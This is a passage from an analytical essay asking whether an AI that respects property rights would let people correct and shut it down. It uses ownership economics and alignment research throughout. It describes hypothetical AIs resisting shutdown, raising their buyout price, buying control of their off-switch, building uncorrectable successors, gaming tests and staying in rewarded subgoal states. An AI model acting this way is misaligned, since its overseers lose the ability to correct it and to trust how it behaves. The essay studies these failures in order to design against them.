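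The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can reach an instrumental state worth −1. It can stay in that state for any number of steps or move on to the terminal goal, which is worth a large amount M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

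Suppose the learned reward gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent getting close to the goal. Under this reward, a full cycle earns only about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there forever, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of this kind is enough to cause this if M is large and the agent takes long enough to leave the common state. They also show that a standard learning method, given people's choices between single steps, can reward states entirely for what they lead to.

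An agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had learned its reward from people, climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Similarly, an AI whose users want it to shut down might get learned reward for steps towards shutting down, and so keep running to collect more.

Their theorems about the harm cover only the three-state example, and they leave a general result to later work. But the mistake is serious for a project that aims to train instrumental goals into an AI. A subgoal is friendly because the agent pursues it only as far as a larger plan requires. If training rewards the subgoal for its own sake, the agent learns it as a terminal goal and loses that restraint, like a baker who never stops buying cocoa. An AI rewarded for asking the villagers' permission might keep asking and never build the bridge.

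### A language model and a stranger's property

Today's most capable agents are language models that work on real computers, where other people's property includes software projects and accounts. In a hypothetical test, such an agent gets a task it could finish faster by damaging a stranger's software project, and it damages the project in 40 of 100 runs.

The testers could then repeat the runs, this time telling the model that the project belongs to a real person with no connection to the test. If it still did the damage in about 40 runs, learning about the owner would have made no difference. If the same model answered in a separate conversation that such damage would be wrong, it would be recognising the norm and breaking it, as Critch thought AIs could. Asking models about property would then be a poor way to find out whether they respect it.

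A later model might do the damage in only 10 runs. But if it also said more often that it was being tested, the testers could not tell whether it respected a stranger's property more or was only better at recognising tests.

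## Whether respecting property lets people correct and shut down an AI

An AI that leaves a stranger's software alone might still refuse to let its own developers switch it off. According to the fifth premise, respect for the division of control should prevent this. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar question about firms, which is who decides when an agreement doesn't settle what happens next. Their usual answer is the owner of whatever the decision is about. By that answer, who may correct or shut down an AI depends largely on who owns it.

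### What contracts leave out

Suppose a publisher has a contract with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, point out that whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more. They call this a *residual control right*, the right to decide about an asset in any case a contract doesn't cover. In their theory, owning something means holding these rights.

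Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract sets the quantity and price of the coal but not its ash content. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. The mine can keep supplying high-ash coal or charge a high price to switch to cleaner coal, because the plant has no other supplier nearby. If the plant owned the mine, it could order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refused.

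In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduce ownership to one power, the power to exclude others from an asset. A firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest of the firm running, while a customer can only stop dealing with the firm altogether. Similarly, a computer's owner can remove one AI and run another, but a customer who dislikes an AI's work can only stop buying it.

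The right to correct an AI has to be residual, because nobody can list in advance every situation where people might want to use it. For example, a rule that the AI must stop if it starts drugging its users would not help with a failure nobody had thought of.

### Who pays for checking the AI's work

People often discover that an AI needs correcting only because someone has checked its work. Suppose checking costs a person 4 and raises the joint return to that person and whoever controls the AI by 6, for a net gain of 2. No court could tell how carefully the person checked, so the two sides cannot specify the level of care in a contract. They have to bargain over the 6 after the person has already spent the 4.

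If they split the gain evenly, the person gets 3 and would lose 1 overall by checking, so nobody checks. Now suppose the person owns the machine. The owner can act on most of the findings without anyone's agreement, for instance by restoring an earlier version of the AI, and so secures 4 of the 6. The two sides split the remaining 2 evenly. The person now gets 5 and would gain 1 overall by checking, so they check.

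This is a good argument for human ownership as long as human effort matters most. But suppose the AI wants resources for its own projects, and can spend 12 units learning a skill that raises the joint return by 20. If the person owns the machine, the AI gets half of the increase, or 10, which is less than the 12 it would spend, so it doesn't learn the skill. If the AI owns the machine, it can secure 16 alone and gets half of the other 4, for a total of 18, so it learns the skill.

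| Owner of the machine | What happens | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The person checks, and the AI doesn't learn | 2 |
| The AI | The AI learns, and nobody checks | 8 |

The AI should own the machine if the aim is to maximize the joint gain. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), an introduction to this work for general readers, suggests that an inventor should own the machine and the distribution channel that an invention needs, because inventing is the hardest task to write a contract for. By that reasoning, an AI that did most of the inventing would be the natural owner. The table leaves out what people would lose if an unchecked AI went wrong. If they expect to lose more than 6, the person should own the machine, but the reason is then the danger rather than whose effort is more productive.

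Ownership also affects whom a worker tries to please. In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef on a yacht can learn a cuisine at a cost of 100, which would be worth 240 to a tycoon who likes to entertain there. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three have to agree and split the 240 three ways, so the chef would get only 80 and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the tycoon can replace the skipper and split the 240, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine. An AI that depends on other people's computers would likewise have a reason to satisfy their owners, at least until it could obtain its own.

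The theory's foundation is disputed. According to VoxEU, an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to change his views on residual control rights. Roughly, they showed that even if people cannot describe future circumstances, they can agree on a procedure that makes both sides reveal the facts later, as long as they can foresee what is at stake. Such a contract may do as well as a complete one. This objection is weaker for AI, because people may not be able to foresee even the stakes.

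### Alignment as an incomplete contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reward function that designers give an AI to a contract with an employee. Both leave things out for similar reasons. People don't think of every case, adding detail takes too much work, and some of what they want is impossible to state in a usable form. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

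In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase, which its reward doesn't account for. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the person's contract, including one about breakages. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AIs to be able to consult such outside rules and fill the gaps in their rewards themselves.

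Even an AI that did this well might get shutdown wrong. Custom lets an employer tell a worker to stop, but it also lets the worker resign, and it doesn't let the employer alter the worker's brain. An AI that applied the rules for employees could therefore accept dismissal but refuse modification, while one that applied the rules for machines would accept both. The unwritten term about correction thus depends on whether the AI counts as property.

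Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss property rights, but as a way to improve incentives. Economists sometimes recommend selling a firm to the person who runs it, so that they benefit from good decisions that no contract could specify. For an AI that tags photographs on a social network, the equivalent might be a reward that also depends on the network's size, revenue and reputation. Such a reward might improve the tags, but it does not give anyone the power to stop the AI.

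Their distinction between formal and real authority, which they take from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, is more useful here. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is the ability to get one's decision carried out. An AI's owner may have only formal authority over it if they don't understand its plans or can't do without it. Hart notes that buying the coal mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because the manager could still demand a huge raise for producing cleaner coal. Similarly, a hospital may own its AI's off switch but be unable to use it because it can't treat patients without the AI.

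In Aghion and Tirole's model, a worker who expects a well-informed boss to overrule them has less reason to gather information. A boss can therefore sometimes get better work by staying ignorant, because this makes a promise not to interfere credible. Anyone who wants a corrigible AI has to give up this advantage, because people can correct only what they know about.

*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) uses the comparison with contracts to explain the alignment problem, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites it. In *Delegation Rights* (2026), Zhang and Xu apply the ownership theory directly to AI agents. They ask who should decide whether an AI may operate a person's account on a platform such as an online shop. The parties in their model are the user, the company that provides the AI, and the platform. The user's investment includes the effort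 of monitoring the AI.

The user's bargaining payoff in this model includes a sixth of what the user and the AI company could earn without the platform's cooperation. If monitoring raises that amount by 6, a protected right to use the AI is worth an extra 1 to the user. If the platform may block the AI at will, the user loses that extra 1 and has less reason to monitor. Under full user control, however, the AI company doesn't bear all the security and privacy risks it creates. Zhang and Xu therefore favour a certificate that protects an AI's access only if it meets conditions such as keeping audit logs and letting the user withdraw permission at any time. In their scheme, the AI holds no right of its own, and its authority ends when the user revokes it.

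### Five cases

Suppose an AI always respects the division of control. How far it meets the four requirements of the 2015 definition depends on who owns what:

| Case | What respect for property requires | What corrigibility requires |
|---|---|---|
| People own the machine and press stop | Let the machine stop | Stop, and help if the button fails |
| The AI owns itself and people press stop | Nothing, so the AI may refuse | Stop |
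| A thief presses stop | Uphold the owner's control | Follow the principal, who is not the thief |
| The AI persuades the owner to sign control away | Honour the agreement, unless there was fraud | Don't manipulate the owner, and keep people able to correct the AI |
| The AI spends money it earned on a successor | Spend only what belongs to it | Make sure the same people can correct the successor |

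When people own the machine, respect for property gives them most of what they want from a stop button. But suppose a cable behind the button has come loose. The AI didn't loosen it and nobody has asked about it, so the AI violates no right by keeping quiet. A corrigible AI would repair the cable or at least report it. Grossman and Hart mention that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, which would let the owner inspect the button at any time, but the AI still wouldn't have to volunteer what an inspection would find.

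The owner may also have given up the right to stop the machine. A lease that runs until Friday may forbid the owner from stopping it on Wednesday. A single AI can also have several owners. One company may own the computers and another the AI's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. If the owner of the computers stops the AI there, a copy could keep running elsewhere without violating that owner's rights.

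An AI that owns itself could treat an attempt to switch it off as a trespass. People could still offer to pay it to stop, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think people may have to buy out AIs that can resist changes to their rewards. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI, and its legal purchases of land that people need cost them 60. They won't pay 100 to save 60, so the AI continues. If it were costing them 150, splitting the gain evenly would give a price of 125. The AI could then raise the price to 175 by increasing their losses to 250. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise this incentive to demand more for a later change, and suggest that designers plan the first rewards with the buyout in mind.

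One compromise would make control depend on events. Hart describes venture capital contracts in which investors gain control if a company's earnings fall below a set level. Similarly, an AI could run itself until some measure of its conduct fell below a set level, and then people would take control. Both sides would have to be able to verify the measure, and the AI would have a reason to distort it.

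When a thief steals an AI, respecting property and being corrigible mostly require the same behavior, but the economists' definition of ownership creates a problem. Grossman and Hart count only the rights that the owner has not given away and that nobody has taken by force. Under this definition, a thief who fully controls the machine has also acquired the right to stop it. The property-rights proposal requires that the owner keep their rights after the theft.

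The AI must also judge who is a thief, and an AI that would rather keep running may be too quick to suspect people. Suppose it is 90% sure that the person at the button is a thief. Stopping for a thief does the owner 5 units of harm, while ignoring the real owner does 100. The expected harm is 4.5 if the AI stops and 10 if it carries on, so it should stop. Where a pause does little harm, it is safer for the AI to let too many people stop it than too few. It would be dangerous to apply the same reasoning to an order to hand over the owner's money.

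Under Hume's rules, property changes hands by consent, so an owner can give up control of an AI without violating anyone's rights. Suppose the owner values control at 40 and the AI offers 50. Both gain from the sale, but the neighbours will lose 1,000 if nobody can stop the AI. They have no say, because they never owned that control. A court might cancel the sale if the AI had lied, but the AI could also persuade the owner with true statements chosen for their effect. A corrigible AI would not try this. It should arguably decline even an unprompted offer from the owner, since the sale would leave people unable to correct it. One remedy is to make the right to stop the AI inalienable, so that owners cannot sell it. But this would limit property rights, and respect for existing rights gives no reason to add that limit.

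Whether the AI may pay for a successor depends on whose money it is. If someone owns the AI, its earnings presumably belong to the owner, and spending them without permission is theft. But an owner might let the AI keep some of its earnings. It could then rent computers and train a successor that nobody else has any right to stop. Rubi Hudson, in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives two reasons why an AI might prefer a successor that people can't correct. A corrigible one may cost more to build, and it is less useful for the AI's goal because people might later change what it works for. Control could therefore pass from people to an AI that nobody can correct, through purchases that violate nobody's property rights.

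### An AI without a principal

An AI that merely respects the constraints on subgoals need not have a principal, which Harms considered a major difference between the proposal and corrigibility. Without a principal, it is also hard to say who may spend the money in the AI's pocket. Harms wondered whether the AI was supposed to serve the nearest person or the combined will of some group.

Suppose the AI holds 100 units of money that belong to nobody in particular. Ana wants the money for a flood wall and Ben wants it for a road, and each project costs 100 units. The AI hinders one project if it pays for the other, and hinders both if it keeps the money.

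The stop button creates the same conflict. Ana wants to switch the AI off, while Ben needs it to finish his harvest. If a hundred of Ben's neighbours also want the AI to keep running, general corrigibility seems to favour ignoring Ana. That would be a serious failure if Ana were the programmer who had just found a fault in it.

Ownership can resolve this. If Ana owns the AI, Ben is entitled only to the help she promised him, and switching the AI off takes nothing else that belongs to him. But the argument from subgoals doesn't show that Ana owns the AI, just as the constraints on the chefs in the restaurant don't determine who may close the kitchen.

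An AI's owner is also not necessarily the right principal. Harms points out that programmers, owners, users and supervisors are all plausible candidates. The company that owns an AI might want to keep it running after its programmers have found a fault, and an AI that respects property would then side with the company.

### Designs that specify correction directly

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training an AI whose only goal is to help a designated principal understand, guide, correct and control it. The AI would acquire resources only as the principal directs and for the principal's use, so the principal could spend any money the AI held. It would also report a flaw such as a loose cable, because hiding it would reduce the principal's control.

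In one of Potham and Harms's examples, a principal tells an AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the cans that are still good to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the AI was pursuing something other than the principal's control. They propose a plan for training and testing corrigible AIs but do not yet report results. They leave teams of several principals for later work.

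Nayebi proposes five ranked objectives, which include deference, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, and doing the ordinary task. In the multi-step version, a "control meter" tracks how much oversight people have lost. A corrigible AI may not take an action expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. That should rule out buying its freedom from the owner, if the meter counts the sale as a loss of control. The truthfulness objective would not rule it out, because it requires only that each sentence be true, and an AI can mislead someone with true sentences.

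Successors in this design inherit all five objectives. Nayebi also proves that no method can determine, for every agent that someone may have tampered with, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. However, checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Hudson's method changes how the AI scores its actions. With each action, the AI also chooses whether to accept or reject updates to its goal, and shutdown counts as an update. Its score is the value the action would have for the original goal *if the AI rejected updates*, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch first costs 1, and an AI that leaves the switch alone and accepts updates can expect only 4, because people may stop it. With δ at 0.1, the scores are:

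| Action | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept updates | 4 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The AI now does best by leaving the switch alone and accepting updates. Unplugging the switch loses 1 and gains nothing, because the score already assumes that updates will not interfere. The AI considers only the score of its current action, so it has no future plan to protect from a change of goal. A weakness is that the AI has no strict reason to avoid sabotage when it would lose nothing by it. Hudson therefore advises developers to design the correction channel so that the AI would lose something by disrupting it.

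The method covers only updates that arrive through "proper channels", which the designers define. In one gridworld experiment, the agent crossed squares that might send a proper or an improper shutdown signal. It could disable either kind in advance, but was supposed to disable only the improper ones. Agents with the new goal usually did so, while the alternatives Hudson tested almost never did. This resembles the case of the thief, except that the simulation specified in advance which signals were proper.

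In another experiment, an agent picked fruit and received an update if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. A large reward for accepting updates worked fairly well but led the agent to walk past ripe fruit to get updated. The agent with the new goal stayed closer to the intended behaviour. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language models that wrote code and were given the new goal in their prompts. The models accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came.

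Hudson penalises an AI for creating successors that are not corrigible, and lets it reject updates to itself and all its descendants so that the bonus rewards it for accepting them. Developers would still need a workable definition of when an AI has created another agent. Hudson also warns that an AI may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and that people may come to depend on an AI so heavily that no available correction would help.

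An AI that never resists correction can still treat other people's property badly. Harms describes an agent that burns the living world for energy to make paperclips. It would burn forests for fuel whether or not anyone tried to stop it, so removing its reasons to resist shutdown would not protect the forests. A principal might also order an AI to empty a neighbour's pantry. The AI that Potham and Harms describe treats commands as part of the principal's power to correct it, and they accept that developers will need to forbid some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Respect for property could provide some of these limits, and an AI that refuses to take the neighbour's food can still switch itself off when its principal tells it to.

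Respect for property does not imply corrigibility either, because an AI that owns itself can leave everyone else's plans alone and still refuse to stop. The fifth premise holds for shutdown and modification only if people have residual control over the AI, including its weights, copies and successors, and cannot sell that control to the AI. Even then, respect for property would not require the AI to report a loose cable or to avoid misleading its owner with true statements.

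## Who defines the rights and who holds them

People can have a lasting right to correct an AI only if somebody gives it to them. The original proposal was meant to spare designers from writing down what people value, but dividing control already means deciding some hard questions about value, such as whose plans matter and who starts out with what.

### Loud music in an empty wood

One commenter under Wentworth and Lorell's post described someone playing loud music in a wood with no other people. The music disturbs the squirrels, but nobody objects. An AI that avoided interfering with any creature's aims couldn't play the music, and it probably couldn't fell a tree or plough a field either. If the rule covered only those who can object, the AI could ignore the squirrels, but it could also ignore babies and people in comas.

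The reply in the thread was that designers do have to point the AI at some region of goals, but the region can be broad, so they need less precision than they would to specify one exact goal. This helps because an AI given a slightly wrong exact goal may work for the wrong thing entirely, whereas a mistake about where a broad region ends makes little difference to an ordinary adult villager. The mistake matters a great deal to anyone near the edge, though. Suppose the music is worth 10 units to the listener and does 0.1 units of harm to each of 200 squirrels. The AI should turn the music off if the region includes squirrels, because the total harm is 20 units, but it counts no harm if the region leaves them out.

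A capable AI could also change which agents are in the region. Suppose designers give every agent in the valley an equal share of the river. The 100 villagers are entitled to all the water until the paperclip planner starts 900 copies of itself, which are then entitled to 90% of it. Designers could prevent this by counting only humans, but then who counts would be decided by the designers rather than by convergence among goals.

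The squirrels could be protected without owning anything. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that the law protects animals by imposing duties on people. A ban on loud music in the nesting season might be all the squirrels need. The villagers would need more than protection, because corrigibility requires that people can change what an AI does, and protection alone gives them no say in the rules.

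### The same herd, but different owners

People can't have noise and quiet in the same place, so any rule about them favours someone. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a confectioner whose machines disturbed the doctor next door. The noise harmed the doctor, but stopping the machines would harm the confectioner. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) adds that if the state doesn't decide which side prevails, the stronger or shrewder side will win.

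Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. One steer destroys $1 of crops a year, two destroy $3 and three destroy $6. Suppose the first steer earns its owner $5, the second $4, the third $2 and a fourth nothing, and the farmer would earn $12 with no cattle nearby.

If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, they will keep only two steers, because a third would earn $2 and add $3 of damage. If the cattle may stray freely, the farmer will pay up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, and the cattle-raiser will accept anything over $2. They might agree on $2.50, and the cattle-raiser would again keep two.

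| Who holds the right | Steers | Payment | Cattle-raiser ends up with | Farmer ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer, who can claim for damage | 2 | $3 to the farmer | $6 | $12 |
| The cattle-raiser, whose cattle may stray | 2 | $2.50 to the cattle-raiser | $11.50 | $6.50 |

The land produces $18 in both cases, but transferring the right from one party to the other also transfers $5.50 of that. Coase shows that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the most productive arrangement whoever holds the right at first. He adds that they can't start bargaining until somebody has decided who holds it. Like the second welfare theorem, his argument covers how people can use resources efficiently but not who should be rich.

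Who gets a right can also affect how the resource is used. As Calabresi and Melamed note, people who have to buy quiet are poorer than people who start with a right to it, so they may settle for more noise.

Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, applies the same reasoning to slavery. If enslaved people may buy their freedom, an owner who refuses to sell gives up the money they would have paid, and so must count it as a cost of keeping them. Demsetz concludes that, if bargaining were costless and wealth effects are set aside, labour would go to the same uses as if the law had made everyone free from the start, except that some people would have had to buy their own freedom. An AI that only cared about efficient use would have no reason to prefer one of these societies to the other. An AI that respected whatever division of rights it found would return runaways to their owners.

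### Consent, compensation and things nobody may sell

Besides deciding who holds a right, a society has to decide how to protect it. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three forms of protection:

- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the thing must get the holder's consent and pay the price the holder asks.
- Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy the thing if they pay a value that a court or some other official body sets.
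- Under a rule of *inalienability*, the holder may not sell the thing, even to a willing buyer.

The AI that paid Ana 40 for her workshop and demolished it was acting as if a liability rule applied.

Liability rules are useful when holdouts would block a worthwhile sale. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, a town wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Each owner values a plot at $8,000, and each of the 100,000 townspeople would pay $100, so the park would cost the owners $8 million and be worth $10 million to the town. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the sale fails. A court can get the park built by setting a price, but it may get the price wrong, for instance if an owner is sentimentally attached to the land and would really have asked for $12,000.

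A person's body needs all three forms of protection. Surgery requires consent, but drivers can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might injure, so compensation has to suffice for accidents. Most countries also forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, whatever the price. An AI that applied a single rule to the body would either allow forced surgery with compensation or forbid driving.

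The best reason to forbid selling votes is that it harms other people. Suppose a law would bring a factory owner 2,000 and cost each of 101 voters 100. Each voter thinks one vote will hardly matter and would sell it for 10. The owner buys 51 votes for 510 and makes a profit of 1,490. The law costs the voters 10,100 in total, and even those who sold their votes are 90 worse off.

The off-switch of a powerful AI resembles the vote in this respect, because many people who don't own the switch could suffer if nobody can use it. Calabresi and Melamed also discuss rules that people adopt to guard against their own later weakness, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. This reason for banning a sale is especially strong if the buyer is an AI that is better at persuasion than the seller. The ban would also have to cover long leases, since a promise not to use the switch for 99 years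 is much like a sale. It would have to rule out compensation too, or the AI could break the switch and pay for a new one.

Salib and Goldstein worried that AIs could not trust a promise never to shut them down, and making the off-switch inalienable would void any such promise from the start. An AI that fears shutdown would then be unable to buy safety on any terms and might have more reason to seek it by force. Whether this danger is greater than the danger of a sale depends on the AI's goals. The danger of force would be small for an AI that Hudson's method had made indifferent to losing the switch, but large for one that wanted above all to keep running.

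### Fur, radio and other new things to own

People have customs about bodies and land, but a powerful AI will also use things that nobody has thought to own. Demsetz theorized that property rights appear when the gains from having people bear the effects of their actions become larger than the cost of setting up and enforcing the rights.

The main evidence comes from Indigenous hunters around Quebec. In the 1630s and 1640s, Jesuit visitors recorded nothing like private hunting land. Overhunting already harmed other hunters, but too little to be worth preventing. The fur trade then made beavers much more valuable, and people hunted them more intensively. By the early eighteenth century, groups were taking temporary plots about two leagues square, and an account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees to show whose ground it was. By the middle of the century the territories were fairly stable.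 Hunters on the south-western plains developed no similar rights. Their animals had less commercial value and wandered over such large areas that keeping them on anyone's plot would not have been worth the effort.

In a made-up example, overhunting costs a group 20 a year and guarding its territory costs 30, so the group does better to leave the land open. If the fur trade raises the loss from overhunting to 100, guarding becomes worthwhile. Guarding would also become worthwhile if cheap sensors and robots cut its cost to 10, even if the loss stayed at 20. An AI could therefore create many new rights, for instance over sunlight or waste heat, just by making them cheap to enforce.

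Demsetz admits that rigorously testing the theory would take far more evidence. If the theory is right, it gives the third premise some support, since people with different aims may all come to see that a resource needs an owner. However, the hunting territories appeared because traders wanted furs, so even the existence of these rights depended on what people valued. The theory also doesn't predict which family gets which valley. And the rights had exceptions that efficiency doesn't obviously explain, such as allowing a starving hunter to kill and eat someone else's beaver as long as he left the fur and the tail.

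Early broadcasting in the United States shows that rights to a new resource can be assigned in different ways. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) describes how stations became free to move onto each other's frequencies in 1926, after a federal court ruled that the Commerce Department had no power to assign wavelengths. Later that year, a judge ordered a new station, Oak Leaves, to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from an established one, which in effect gave frequencies to whoever had used them first. Congress rejected this approach a few months later in the Radio Act of 1927, under which a public commission granted licences when it judged that they served the public interest.

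In 1959 Coase argued that the government should sell radio frequencies. According to Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, experts mocked the idea, and the US government did not hold its first auction until July 1994. By the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion. Hazlett and colleagues stress that deciding how to use the airwaves is separate from deciding who gets to use them.

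Within seventy years, the same country had tried giving frequencies to the first user, to applicants a commission approved, and to the highest bidder. Everyone involved could see that two stations on one frequency would interfere with each other, but that fact was compatible with all three systems.

Coase thought Congress had misunderstood the economics. Moss and Fein find instead that at least some lawmakers knew private rights could prevent interference, but feared that a few owners would end up controlling mass communication. If so, these lawmakers rejected an efficient division because it would have given too few people too much political power. An AI that looked for the division of computing power or energy most useful for most plans could easily miss this concern.

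### Law, inference or a deliberate decision

An AI that respects rights needs an account of what they are, and existing law is the most developed source. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for but to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They argue that the law of a republic, though imperfect, is more legitimate than values that AI companies choose. People broadly agree that the law is found in constitutions, statutes and court decisions, and courts can settle disputes about what it means, whereas ethics has no such procedure. The law also already contains the exceptions for surgery, emergencies and enclosed plots of land, which were hard to account for with a theory of boundaries. And if voters dislike how the law divides control, they can change it through their representatives, which gives people a way to correct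 AIs.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach but calls it a lower bound, because the law leaves many important questions unanswered and can be unjust. In a slave state, for example, an AI that followed the law would have had to follow rules requiring the return of people who escaped. The law also tends to react late to new technology. Between the two court decisions of 1926, such an AI would have found no clear rule against moving onto another station's wavelength. The paper also asks which country's law should apply, since an AI's servers, its developer and the people it affects may all be in different places. More than forty scholars discussed how to develop the idea at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

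The AI could instead work out for itself which division would suit nearly everyone's goals, which is closest to what Wentworth and Lorell hope for. This approach would cover new resources at once, and the AI might recognise that slavery hinders the enslaved person's plans far more than freedom hinders the owner's. But the result depends on which goals the AI includes, as it did in the choice between batteries and the village.

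A worse problem is that the AI would be judging its own case. Suppose it concludes that nearly all goals would be better served if it kept running, but the programmers disagree and try to switch it off. The AI would think they have no right to do so and would resist, so it would not be corrigible in the 2015 sense.

Developers could write down the most important rights. A short list might state that people may always stop and change the AI, that nobody can sell this power, and that the AI may not divert water that villagers use. Such a list is much easier to write than a full account of human values, and developers can revise it when they find a mistake. Its weakness is legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues complain that companies often choose the principles for their AIs in private, with little public input. A company that wrote the list could also favour itself, for instance by entitling only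 its own managers to stop the AI.

A public body would have a better claim to decide, and it could hear from the villagers first. But public bodies are open to pressure from the industries they regulate. Hazlett explains the 1927 Act as a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted supervision in return for protection from new competitors. Moss and Fein think lawmakers' concern for the public was probably more sincere than that, but they don't deny that such bargaining may have played a part.

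An AI could combine the sources by taking most property rights from current law and letting a public body decide about new resources and control of the AI itself. The AI's own conclusions about what most goals share would still be useful as advice, particularly where the law is unjust or doesn't cover a case, as long as people make the final decision. This seems workable, but it gives up much of the original ambition, because people would choose the rights and the AI would only respect them.

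### Losing the valley one sale at a time

Even if rights are divided well at first, people can later lose out without any theft. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, buy things and pay taxes. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AIs do most of the work, people will receive less of this money, and their wants will have less influence on what the economy produces.

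Suppose a villager needs 32 a year to live on. She earns 30 from work and owns ten acres that each bring in 1, so she can save a little. Then cheaper AI labour pushes her wages down to 20. She is now 2 short and sells a fifth of an acre to the planner, at a fair price of 10 an acre. Each year she has less income from land, so she has to sell more than the year before, and by the nineteenth year she has sold everything. If the planner's demand for energy has also raised her living costs to 34, her land runs out in the fourteenth year. In both cases she consented to every sale, and the planner paid the agreed price.

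An AI that respected property would not object to any of this, and neither would one that followed the law, because nobody here breaks the law. Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal compliance can reduce gradual harms from AI, but they mean harms from unlawful acts, such as fraud and discrimination.

One reply is that the planner's demand should make land more valuable. If rents doubled to 2 an acre, the villager would earn 20 from her land as well as 20 in wages, and she would not need to sell. Assadi relied on this when he suggested that people could live off rents and dividends. The reply is strong for people who own enough at the start, but her neighbour who rents a cottage would lose the same wages and pay the higher rent.

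Even the owners may lose control while they get richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, as opposed to *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AIs own 10%, but people's wealth grows by 2% a year and AIs' wealth by 10%. After fifty years people would be 2.7 times as rich but own only 17% of the total, and after a century less than 0.5%. They might live very comfortably, but they could no longer outbid AIs for anything both wanted. If AIs couldn't own property, the same wealth would go to whoever owned the AIs, and most people's share would shrink similarly.

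People could vote to tax this wealth and share it out. Kulveit and colleagues don't rule this out, but they expect the political system to weaken along with wages. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and the companies that earn those profits can spend some of them to influence laws and public opinion. This is a problem for anyone who wants AIs to use the law's definition of rights, because those who gain most from the sales could also pay to change the law.

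*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption in such scenarios that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose control. The assumption matters in the villager's case. If her wages recovered after ten years, she would still have 6.8 acres and could live on her income again. But she would need the planner's consent to buy back the land she had sold.

A law could forbid villagers to sell their last acres, for the same reasons that it forbids them to sell their votes. The ban alone would leave her 2 short in the first year, with nothing to sell. With twelve acres, she could live on 20 in wages without selling anything. The ban would therefore protect her only if the first division had given her enough land, and she would need more than twelve acres if wages fell further.
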